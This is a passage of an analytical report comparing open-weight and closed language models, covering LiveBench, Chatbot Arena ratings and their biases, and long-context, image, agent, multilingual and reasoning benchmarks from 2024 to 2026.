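LiveBench covers more abilities than GSM1k and includes the 405B. White and colleagues built it from 18 tasks, each with about 50 questions, in mathematics, programming, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. They drew many questions from recent material. In one task, a model corrects spelling mistakes they inserted into the abstract of a new scientific paper, and in another it puts the shuffled plot summary of a recent film back in order. They also replace some questions over time and keep the newest ones private for a month.

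Each LiveBench question has a definite answer that software can check. White and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because GPT-4 Turbo misjudged up to 46% of answers to hard mathematics and reasoning problems. They also found that two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did much better on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, than on LiveBench. If the judge favours OpenAI's models, the Arena-Hard scores of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models may be too low.

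In the first results, from June 2024, the best open-weight model was DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model, with 46.8. GPT-4o scored 55.0 and GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) 53.0. General-purpose open-weight models were further behind, with 40.2 for Qwen2 72B and 37.4 for Llama 3 70B. The table below comes from a later version with some new questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the June ones. The overall score averages all six categories, four of which appear in the table.

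| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 58.2 | 53.3 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 52.6 | 46.0 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.1 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 52.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.6 | 42.7 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 60.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 47.1 | 41.6 | 63.7 |
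| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 44.8 | 33.4 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.2 | 34.4 | 32.7 | 37.9 | 69.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.2 | 24.5 | 32.0 | 24.9 | 52.3 |

The margin of error for an overall score is roughly three points, so the 405B was about level with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024). The 405B scored six points above the January GPT-4 Turbo and seven below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's own tests had produced much the same ranking. White and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 72B virtually tied with the 405B, which supports Alibaba's claim about the two models.

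The 405B ranked where it did partly because of its instruction-following score, which was 12 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's (April 2024). Its average across the other five categories was about half a point lower. It was also 13 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics, although Epoch AI found the two level on the older MATH problems. The difference may be due to the other kinds of tasks in LiveBench's mathematics questions, such as filling in missing steps of olympiad proofs. Or the 405B may have been better prepared for MATH, which has been public since 2021, than for newer problems.

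Llama 3.1 70B beat GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) on six of eight measures in Meta's tests, but scored slightly lower overall on LiveBench. Without the instruction-following category, it was more than four points behind, mainly because it scored lower in programming, reasoning and language.

LiveBench does not rule out contamination, because some of its competition problems date from 2023, early enough for models released in 2024 to have been trained on them. White and colleagues first described the benchmark as contamination-free and later as contamination-limited.

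### How much of the parity survived

Meta's claim that the 405B was close to the best closed models largely held up. The 405B scored about the same as GPT-4o on both LiveBench and Epoch AI's tests. The main contrary evidence is the rerun by Cloutier and colleagues. None of these tests directly compared the 405B with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but it had very likely surpassed that model too, because it clearly beat GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) on LiveBench, and GPT-4 Turbo was at least as good as the original on most tests.

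The evidence that smaller open-weight models caught up is weaker. Llama 3 70B came within two or three points of GPT-4 (June 2023) on MMLU and on unseen arithmetic, but Llama 3.1 70B's apparent lead over GPT-4 Turbo disappeared on newer and more varied tasks. Mixtral 8x22B had matched the original GPT-4 on MATH and GPQA in Meta's tests but scored almost 14 points below GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) on LiveBench.

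## Human preference votes

The tests so far mostly grade answers against a key or run them as code, but people also use language models for open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter, which have no single correct answer. In 2024 the best-known comparison of models on such requests was Chatbot Arena, a public website run by the research organisation LMSYS. Its visitors vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In these votes, open-weight models matched the original GPT-4 in April 2024 and GPT-4 Turbo by early May, and Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-4 Turbo that summer.

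### How votes become ratings

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting procedure. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, which the site picks and labels A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A simple win percentage would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents. LMSYS instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts the result of any pairing:

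P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models don't have to be compared directly, because results against shared opponents link their ratings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which applies the formula to Arena votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out "both are bad" votes.

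In March 2024, Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* listed GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) with a rating of 1251 and GPT-4 (March 2023) with 1185. This 66-point lead gives GPT-4 Turbo an expected win rate against GPT-4 of 1 / (1 + 10^(−66/400)), or 59%. A 400-point lead would give 91%. The expected win rate depends only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change it.

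*Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that LMSYS adopted this method in December 2023 because it gave more stable ratings than the site's earlier chess-style Elo system. LMSYS also began to rate the versions of GPT-4 separately. In the March 2024 table, the June 2023 version was 27 points below the original, so a rival could rank above that version but still below the original.

### Three open-weight models against GPT-4

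The highest open-weight entry in that table was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B at 1148, ten points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 37 below the original March 2023 version. Cohere's Command R+ closed the gap. On 9 April, Willison (2024) noted in *Command R+ now ranked 6th on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena* that it had passed one version of GPT-4. This was presumably the June version, because the Arena's announcement, quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Who Needs OpenAI's GPT-4?*, put Command R+ level with the March version after more than 13,000 votes. GPT-4 Turbo was still well ahead of both.

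Llama 3 70B came out nine days later and tied with GPT-4 Turbo. The results below come from LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?*, published on 8 May 2024. They exclude ties, which made up about a third of the votes.

| Opponent | Votes | Llama 3 70B's win rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 349 | 50.7% | ±5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 881 | 48.6% | ±3.3 |
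| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1,437 | 47.7% | ±2.6 |

None of these win rates differs from 50% by more than the margin of error. LMSYS also checked whether repeated prompts or a few very active voters had distorted the result. Removing duplicate prompts changed the win rates by at most 1.4 points, and giving each voter equal weight made almost no difference to Llama's overall win rate.

Llama 3.1 405B rose higher. About a week after its release, MSPoweruser's *Meta's Llama 3.1 scores impressive head-to-head comparison to GPT-4o* reported that it ranked third, level with Google's Gemini Advanced and behind GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post on Hugging Face put it fifth, probably because the two sources counted tied models differently. By late August, newer closed models had pushed it down to sixth, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It was still one place behind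 GPT-4o (May 2024) and five ahead of the best GPT-4 Turbo.

### The gap at the top

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, the best closed model on the Arena led the best open-weight model by 8.04% in early January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025, when Google's best model had 1,385 points and DeepSeek's had 1,362.

Percentages express this gap poorly because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If every rating were 1,000 points lower, the same 23-point lead would be 6.4%. The expected win rate is easier to interpret. With a 23-point lead in February 2025, the closed model would be expected to win about 53% of votes. If the best closed model had about 1,250 points in January 2024, as it did in March, its lead was about 93 points and its expected win rate was 63%.

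The following year's edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, uses ratings that LMSYS adjusted for writing style. It puts GPT-4 (March 2023) 174 points ahead of the best open-weight model in May 2023, which corresponds to a 73% win rate for GPT-4. By August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B had cut the gap to seven points, a 51% win rate. The gap then widened to 49 points in March 2026.

The seven-point figure is hard to reconcile with LMSYS's late-August ranking, which had the 405B sixth even after adjusting for style. Stanford HAI took its figures from a historical record downloaded in March 2026, so a different date within August or a later recalculation could explain the discrepancy.

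### Meta's own comparisons

Meta also had annotators compare the 405B's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It collected about 7,000 prompts, which covered programming and reasoning as well as English, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Some were part of longer conversations. About 60% of the prompts were hard and 10% were easy. The teams that built the model could not see the prompts.

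The annotators rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only if one was "better" or "much better", not "slightly better". Meta left ties out of the win rates.

| Opponent | 405B ahead | About level | 405B behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | Reasoning and programming in longer conversations | Most other categories | Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese |
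| GPT-4o | Some categories | English | Some categories |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | English | Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese | Programming and reasoning |

In a separate comparison on about 2,000 prompts that required running code, annotators preferred the 405B to GPT-4o for text-only tasks and for drawing graphs, but preferred GPT-4o when the user had uploaded a file.

These results broadly agree with the Arena, where the 405B was close to GPT-4o. Against GPT-4 Turbo, Meta's model did worse than its Arena ranking would suggest, so Meta probably did not tilt the comparison much in its own favour. Meta acknowledged that tone, structure and length heavily influenced the annotators, and said it was training its models to do better on these qualities.

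### Length and formatting

If voters reward long, neatly formatted answers, a model can gain rating points without becoming more accurate. LMSYS tried to separate the two by adding style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here β_A and β_B are the two models' strengths, z measures how their answers differ in style, γ is the effect of those differences on voters, and σ is the logistic function. The style measures are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens matter much more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

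Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If LMSYS scaled the length measure by its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of votes between equally strong models, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points.

The table gives ranks from late August 2024, with and without the adjustment for style. LMSYS also ranked the models on hard prompts alone.

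| Model | All prompts | Adjusted for style | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | 17 | 13 | 15 | 13 |

GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, had tied with Llama 3.1 405B for sixth place but dropped to 11th after the adjustment for length and formatting. The 405B kept its overall rank and rose one place on hard prompts. Long or well-formatted answers therefore do not explain why it ranked above GPT-4 Turbo, though the adjustment widened its gap with GPT-4o.

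The adjustment can also go too far. Some answers are longer because they include useful reasoning, and LMSYS conceded that its method cannot tell them from padded ones. The method also did not cover tone, but Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji and sentiment to the controls in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

### Easy prompts and missing experts

Llama 3 70B tied with GPT-4 Turbo partly because of the kinds of prompts people submitted. LMSYS used GPT-4 Turbo to score each prompt by how many of seven criteria it met, such as requiring specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Llama's win rate against the top models fell from over 50% to the low 40s as prompts met more criteria, but only about 27% of a sample of Arena prompts counted as hard. Llama won about 60% of votes on open-ended creative requests, such as writing the first chapter of a novel, and did worst on subjects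 such as mathematics and translation.

This helps explain why the same model trailed GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) by almost 16 points on LiveBench, which has no purely creative tasks. Llama's answers were also friendlier and used more exclamation marks than its rivals'. These traits were slightly more common in the answers that won, but the difference was too small to show that they mattered much.

Ruder (2024), who works for Cohere, celebrates its model's rank in *Command R+* but points to two other weaknesses of the votes. Short conversations rarely test advanced abilities, and voters can mistake a confident answer for a correct one. The crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT for Gudibande and colleagues made the same mistake.

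The Arena's visitors also ask about some subjects far more than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. It adds that software developers are overrepresented among the visitors and that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes tasks such as analysing a long contract. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of skill at long or specialist work.

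### Private testing

Singh and colleagues also found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten such versions and Meta tested 27, shortly before it released Llama 4.

Even if all the versions are equally good, chance will put some above their true rating, and a developer who picks the highest score picks the version that chance raised most. The researchers demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

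The size of the effect is in dispute. The audit reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena, which operates the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says that new votes after release remove it.

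A rough calculation supports the lower figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of (400 / ln 10) × 2/√3000, or about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would on average be rated 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Luck is only part of the advantage, because the versions usually differ. LMArena regards choosing the version that voters like best as real improvement. The critics reply that this version may be better only at pleasing Arena voters. They trained a small model on three mixtures of data and found that as the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its MMLU score did not improve. LMArena points out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect on human votes.

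### Which models the Arena favours

Developers can learn from the prompts their models receive, and closed models receive more of them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. LMArena countered that open models accounted for 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count models with public training data and code separately. Adding those models' 8.9% brings the total for downloadable models to 38.6%.

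The site also showed some closed models far more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with 17.9% for Meta's. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The site had stopped showing about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones. Retired models get no votes on new kinds of prompts, so their ratings are less reliable, but not necessarily lower.

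Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers behind the audit work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and LMArena is defending its own site. LMArena says any developer may test privately and that it published its rules in March 2024. After the criticism, it promised to mark retired models and to label scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

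Unequal access to data probably helped closed models overall, so the Arena may overstate how far open-weight models trailed them. Meta is an exception because it releases its weights but tested more private versions than anyone else. But the counts of private tests date from 2025, and the evidence for earlier testing is mostly circumstantial, such as Google and OpenAI trading first place within days in November 2024. For Llama 3 70B, the Arena's many easy prompts probably mattered more, and they helped the model.

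## Abilities in which open-weight models still trailed

The tests on which open-weight models matched GPT-4 consist mostly of short questions, and most prompts on the Arena are short too. In 2024 the best closed models usually kept a lead on tests involving whole books, pictures, tasks that take many steps, and languages with little text online. OpenAI opened a further gap in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

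### Advertised and usable context length

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had an advertised context length of 128,000 tokens, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. But a model may accept a long text without being able to use it.

The most common test of how well models handle long texts is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides a sentence such as "the magic number is 12345" among unrelated essays and asks for the number. Almost every model passes. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced 13 harder tasks that a computer can generate at any length. In some, the model must find one needle among several similar ones. In others, it traces a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) back to a number, finds the most frequent words in a list, or answers a question from one relevant paragraph among many irrelevant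 ones.

RULER tested each model at six text lengths, with 500 examples per task. It counted a length as effective if the model's average score at that length was above 85.6%, the score of the small Llama 2 7B on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Advertised length | Effective length | Score at 32K | Score at 64K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 1M | over 128K | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.4 |
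| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 128K | 64K | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 94.8 | 88.4 | 66.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1M | 64K | 89.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 |
| Command R+ | 128K | 32K | 92.0 | 84.3 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 128K | 32K | 94.1 | 79.8 | 53.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64K | 32K | 90.9 | 84.7 | 31.7 |

Llama 3.1 70B kept up with GPT-4 Turbo to 64,000 tokens but fell 15 points behind at 128,000. The cause is more likely to be how Meta trained the model on long texts than its size. Two smaller models did better at 128,000 tokens. GLM-4 9B, an open-weight model from China, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0, ten points more than the 70B model. Larger models did better in the one family where Hsieh and colleagues could compare sizes with the same training.

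### Whole books and long documents

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tests models on novels rather than the artificial texts used in RULER. Readers of 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, wrote pairs of claims about the same event or character, one true and one false. The model receives the entire book and one claim at a time, and it earns a point only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing therefore scores 25%, and a model that calls every claim true scores zero. Other readers who checked 152 of the claims agreed with the original labels 97% of the time.

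On this test, called NoCha, GPT-4o scored 55.8%, Claude 3 Opus 49.4% and GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) 40.2%. All the open-weight models scored below the guessing rate. The best, Cohere's Command R, scored 22.5%. The larger Command R+, which had tied with the original GPT-4 in the Arena's votes, scored 17.3%. Gemma-10M, a tiny model with an advertised context length of 10 million tokens, scored 7.5%.

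Needle tests had shown little of this gap. On a set of eight, Command R scored 84.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 89.6%. Each needle is a single sentence, whereas about half of a sample of NoCha pairs required reasoning over the whole book. The closed models solved 42% of those pairs and 60% of the pairs that needed only one or two sentences from the book.

Karpinska and colleagues ran their tests before Llama 3.1 came out, and even their shortest book was six times as long as Llama 3 could accept. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes Llama 3.1, though its main results cover the 70B model and not the 405B. It covers seven kinds of task, with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The GPT-4o in the table is the August 2024 version.

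| Task | GPT-4o, 8K | Llama 3.1 70B, 8K | GPT-4o, 128K | Llama 3.1 70B, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 90.7 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 73.9 | 74.0 | 70.2 | 56.2 |
| Answering with citations | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 86.9 | 83.5 | 50.0 | 24.5 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.8 | 31.2 | 59.3 | 56.3 |
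| Summarizing | 28.3 | 26.1 | 43.2 | 31.6 |
| Learning a task from many examples | 82.6 | 71.6 | 86.3 | 81.4 |
| Average | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 49.7 |

GPT-4o's lead grew from 4 points to 15 as the input became longer. Two tasks account for about 60% of the 15-point gap: ranking passages, and writing a long answer that cites the passages supporting each sentence. Llama did the second task about as well as GPT-4o when given 8,000 tokens of passages, so it was evidently able to cite, but it could barely do so when the passages filled its context.

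Only some closed models were ahead. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 64.4 at 128,000 tokens, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 38.4. The model that Yen and colleagues list as GPT-4 averaged 39.2. It must be a version of GPT-4 Turbo, because the original GPT-4 could not take in that much text. Llama 3.1 70B scored ten points higher than GPT-4 Turbo on this test, whereas GPT-4 Turbo scored higher on RULER. On both tests, the best closed models were well ahead.

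Since then, advertised context lengths have grown. The ten models in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) accept between 300,000 and 10 million tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the gap on ordinary questions had become small. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests reasoning over large document collections, GPT-5 scored 82.0 at that length and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 78.1. At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 50.7 and the open-weight MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6. More recently, DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its largest model retrieved text from a million tokens better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but not as well as Claude Opus 4.6.

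Open-weight models also still do badly on some unusual searches. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random words and asked for the one place where five words in a row are in alphabetical order. Opus 4.6 found it 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 62%, but none of the three open-weight models exceeded 8%. Part of this gap comes from a limit of 16,000 tokens on the models' output, including their reasoning. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4 reached 92%.

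### Images

Llama 3.1 405B takes only text, while GPT-4o also accepts images. In September 2024, Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, each released the weights of a large model that can read images.

The standard test was MMMU, which pairs college-level questions in 30 subjects with diagrams, charts, medical scans or sheet music. The models' developers reported the scores below.

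| Model | Developer | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI | 69.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | Alibaba | 64.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | OpenAI | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Meta | 60.3 |
| Molmo 72B | Ai2 | 54.1 |

Developers usually report MMMU scores on a set of 900 questions, which gives a margin of error of about three points. Within that margin, Alibaba's model matched GPT-4 Turbo five months after GPT-4 Turbo's general release, but it still trailed GPT-4o.

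Meta built Llama 3.2 90B by adding an image encoder and connecting layers to Llama 3.1 70B. It left the language model's weights unchanged, which preserved the model's ability with text. Ai2 trained Molmo on image descriptions that people had spoken, without using the output of any closed model. Molmo's low MMMU score probably exaggerates its weakness at interpreting images, because the test also requires a lot of academic knowledge. When Ai2 asked people to compare answers to questions about images, Molmo came a close second to GPT-4o.

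### Acting over many steps

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command to type, and the program carries it out and returns the result so that the model can choose the next action. *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 models as agents on tasks that included working with an operating system, querying a database, playing games and using websites. GPT-4 and other leading commercial models did far better than the open-weight ones. But the study left out open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or more for lack of computing power, so the open-weight models it did test were much smaller than GPT-4.

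Programming offers a better comparison. *SWE-bench* (2023) consists of 2,294 problems that users or developers reported in 12 real Python projects. The model receives the problem and the project's code, and must edit the code to pass a set of tests. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. Some tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests accepted only one particular solution. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore put together a more reliable version, SWE-bench Verified, as *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains.

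DeepSeek ran this version for its V3 report in December 2024:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | 
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.8 |

Llama 3.1 405B was only about a point behind GPT-4o at writing short functions in Meta's tests, but it was 14 points behind at repairing a large program. DeepSeek-V3 overtook GPT-4o on repairs in December but was still nine points behind Claude.

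The models ranked similarly on cybersecurity tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested agents on 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, in which competitors find a flaw in a system and use it to obtain a secret piece of text. Each agent had one attempt per task, with up to 15 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks (17.5%), GPT-4o five (12.5%), Llama 3.1 405B three (7.5%) and Llama 3 70B two (5%). None solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

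With only 40 tasks, a difference of two between GPT-4o and the 405B could easily be chance. The researchers also ran the tasks with a series of questions that led the agent towards the solution. With this help the 405B solved six tasks, as many as Claude and one fewer than GPT-4o, which suggests that it had struggled partly with working out a plan. However, it answered on average only 20.5% of the intermediate questions correctly, compared with 28.7% for GPT-4o and 43.9% for Claude.

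By 2026, open-weight models had come close to proprietary models on many agent tasks. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared small open-weight models with GPT-5 on tool use. Google's Gemma 4 26B did better than GPT-5 on the simplest tasks and was within nine points of it on all but the hardest, which require 8 to 12 actions under restrictions that apply throughout. GPT-5 completed only 10% of the hardest tasks, and Gemma completed fewer.

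*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested how well models write rules to detect cyberattacks. The best open-weight and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the median open-weight model trailed the median closed one by up to 0.14. Open-weight models still trail more clearly in programming. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's largest model matches two other leading Chinese models as a coding agent, but that all three trail their closed rivals.

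### Languages with little training data

The gap varied by language when Alibaba's annotators graded models in ten languages, though each language had only one annotator. Qwen2 72B beat GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) in Arabic, by 3.86 to 3.44 out of 5, but lost in Thai, by 3.75 to 4.11, and in Indonesian, by 3.83 to 4.09. *LC-Eval* (2025) later tested models on long Arabic documents. GPT-4o checked claims against these texts with an accuracy of 64% by paragraph and 68% by sentence, while the best scores among open-weight models that also accept 128,000 tokens were 60% and 53%.

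All these languages have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, but Irish has far fewer speakers and far less text. *Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Tran and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,020 pairs of sentences, written by fluent speakers, that differ in one point of grammar, such as whether the first consonant of a word changes after a numeral. The model has to pick the correct sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Native speakers scored 90.1%, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, and the three closed models together averaged 68.8%. The open-weight models averaged 50.7%.

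This result probably overstates the gap. McGiff and colleagues scored the closed models on the answers they wrote but the open-weight models on the probability they gave to each option, and a change of method can move scores a lot. With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama 4 Scout rose from 47.2% to 68.7% and GPT-5 rose to 81.1%, narrowing the gap from 26 points to 12. The researchers also left out the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's. The one model they examined that had extra training on Irish, a version of Llama 2 13B that three of them had adapted earlier, did slightly worse than the original, possibly because there was too little Irish text to learn from.

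### Hard reasoning after o1

On 12 September 2024, when open-weight models had nearly caught up with GPT-4o, OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can correct mistakes and try other approaches. The preview scored 70% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's tests, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 405B and 49% for GPT-4o.

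The full version of o1 followed in December. Epoch AI compared it with Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, then the best downloadable model on the two tests used. Phi-4 scored 20 points lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond and 29 points lower on MATH Level 5.

This gap closed much faster than the one with the original GPT-4. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its own reasoning model, under the permissive MIT licence. It had trained R1 in several stages:

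1. DeepSeek started with the V3 base model and applied group relative policy optimization, the reinforcement learning method that Alibaba also used for Qwen2.5. It gave the model problems with answers that a computer can check and rewarded correct answers in the right format. It did not show the model any examples of reasoning.
2. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.
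3. For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then repeated the reinforcement learning.
4. It used the improved model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 on other subjects, and trained the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and general helpfulness.

DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, against 75.7% for o1. Epoch AI's tests also showed that the gap had narrowed sharply. On MATH Level 5, R1 was two points behind o3-mini, the best model at the time. Because of the American agencies' claims about distillation, it is disputed how much of this DeepSeek achieved independently. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's answers.

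In 2026, open-weight models are close to the frontier in parts of this field. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's new models perform about as well as GPT-5.4 in programming contests, the first time an open-weight model has matched a closed one there.

### Why these abilities lagged

Long documents, agent tasks and hard reasoning all require a model to get many connected steps right. If a task has n steps and the model completes each with probability p, its chance of finishing is p^n. At 20 steps, a model that gets 98% of steps right finishes 67% of tasks, while one that gets 95% right finishes 36%. Two models can therefore score almost equally on single questions but very differently on long tasks. The formula underestimates the success rate of models that notice and correct their mistakes, though o1 and R1 had to be trained to do this. The formula doesn't apply to pictures or Irish grammar,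 where open-weight models more likely lacked suitable training data.

One possible reason closed models were more reliable is that they had more post-training on real use. OpenAI and Google could see what millions of customers did with long documents and tools. Meta's Llama 3.1 paper says that people find annotating very long texts too tedious, so Meta relied mostly on synthetic examples, and only about 0.1% of its fine-tuning examples were long. This fits Llama's loss of the ability to cite as its input grew. The agent results also fit this explanation. *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, says that the AgentBench paper attributed weak results to poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction-following, and suggested training on code and on good examples of long exchanges.

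Developers could make progress without many real users, though. DeepSeek had a small public following in 2024, yet V3 overtook GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, and R1 came close to o1 through training on problems with checkable answers. Post-training can also weaken some abilities. On HELMET's test of learning from many examples, several open-weight models beat GPT-4o at 128,000 tokens, including Jamba 1.5 Mini, which scored 91.0 to GPT-4o's 86.3. Yen and colleagues suspect that heavy instruction training makes closed models worse at this task.

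Some of the gap may have appeared only on new tests because open-weight developers had prepared their models for the standard ones, but that can't explain most of it. NoCha is consistent with this explanation, because its books were new and the researchers kept most of the questions private. But on GSM1k, the new set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B lost only two or three points relative to GPT-4 (June 2023), far less than the 14 points by which the 405B trailed GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. AgentBench and SWE-bench had also been public for at least nine months when the 405B came out, so its developers had time to prepare for them. And on CorpusQA, which appeared after the models it tested, Qwen3 came within four points of GPT-5 at 128,000 tokens.

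Some of the gap also came from the choice of models. Large open-weight models are expensive to run, especially on long inputs, and researchers often tested smaller ones instead, as in the NoCha, HELMET and AgentBench studies. But Llama 3.1 405B was also well behind when DeepSeek tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

The evidence best supports a narrower version of the first explanation, that open-weight developers had done less training on long, many-step tasks, whether or not the examples came from users. They caught up within months in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results and developers can generate as much practice material as they can afford, which they cannot do for Irish text.

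## The lag in months, calculated from combined capability scores

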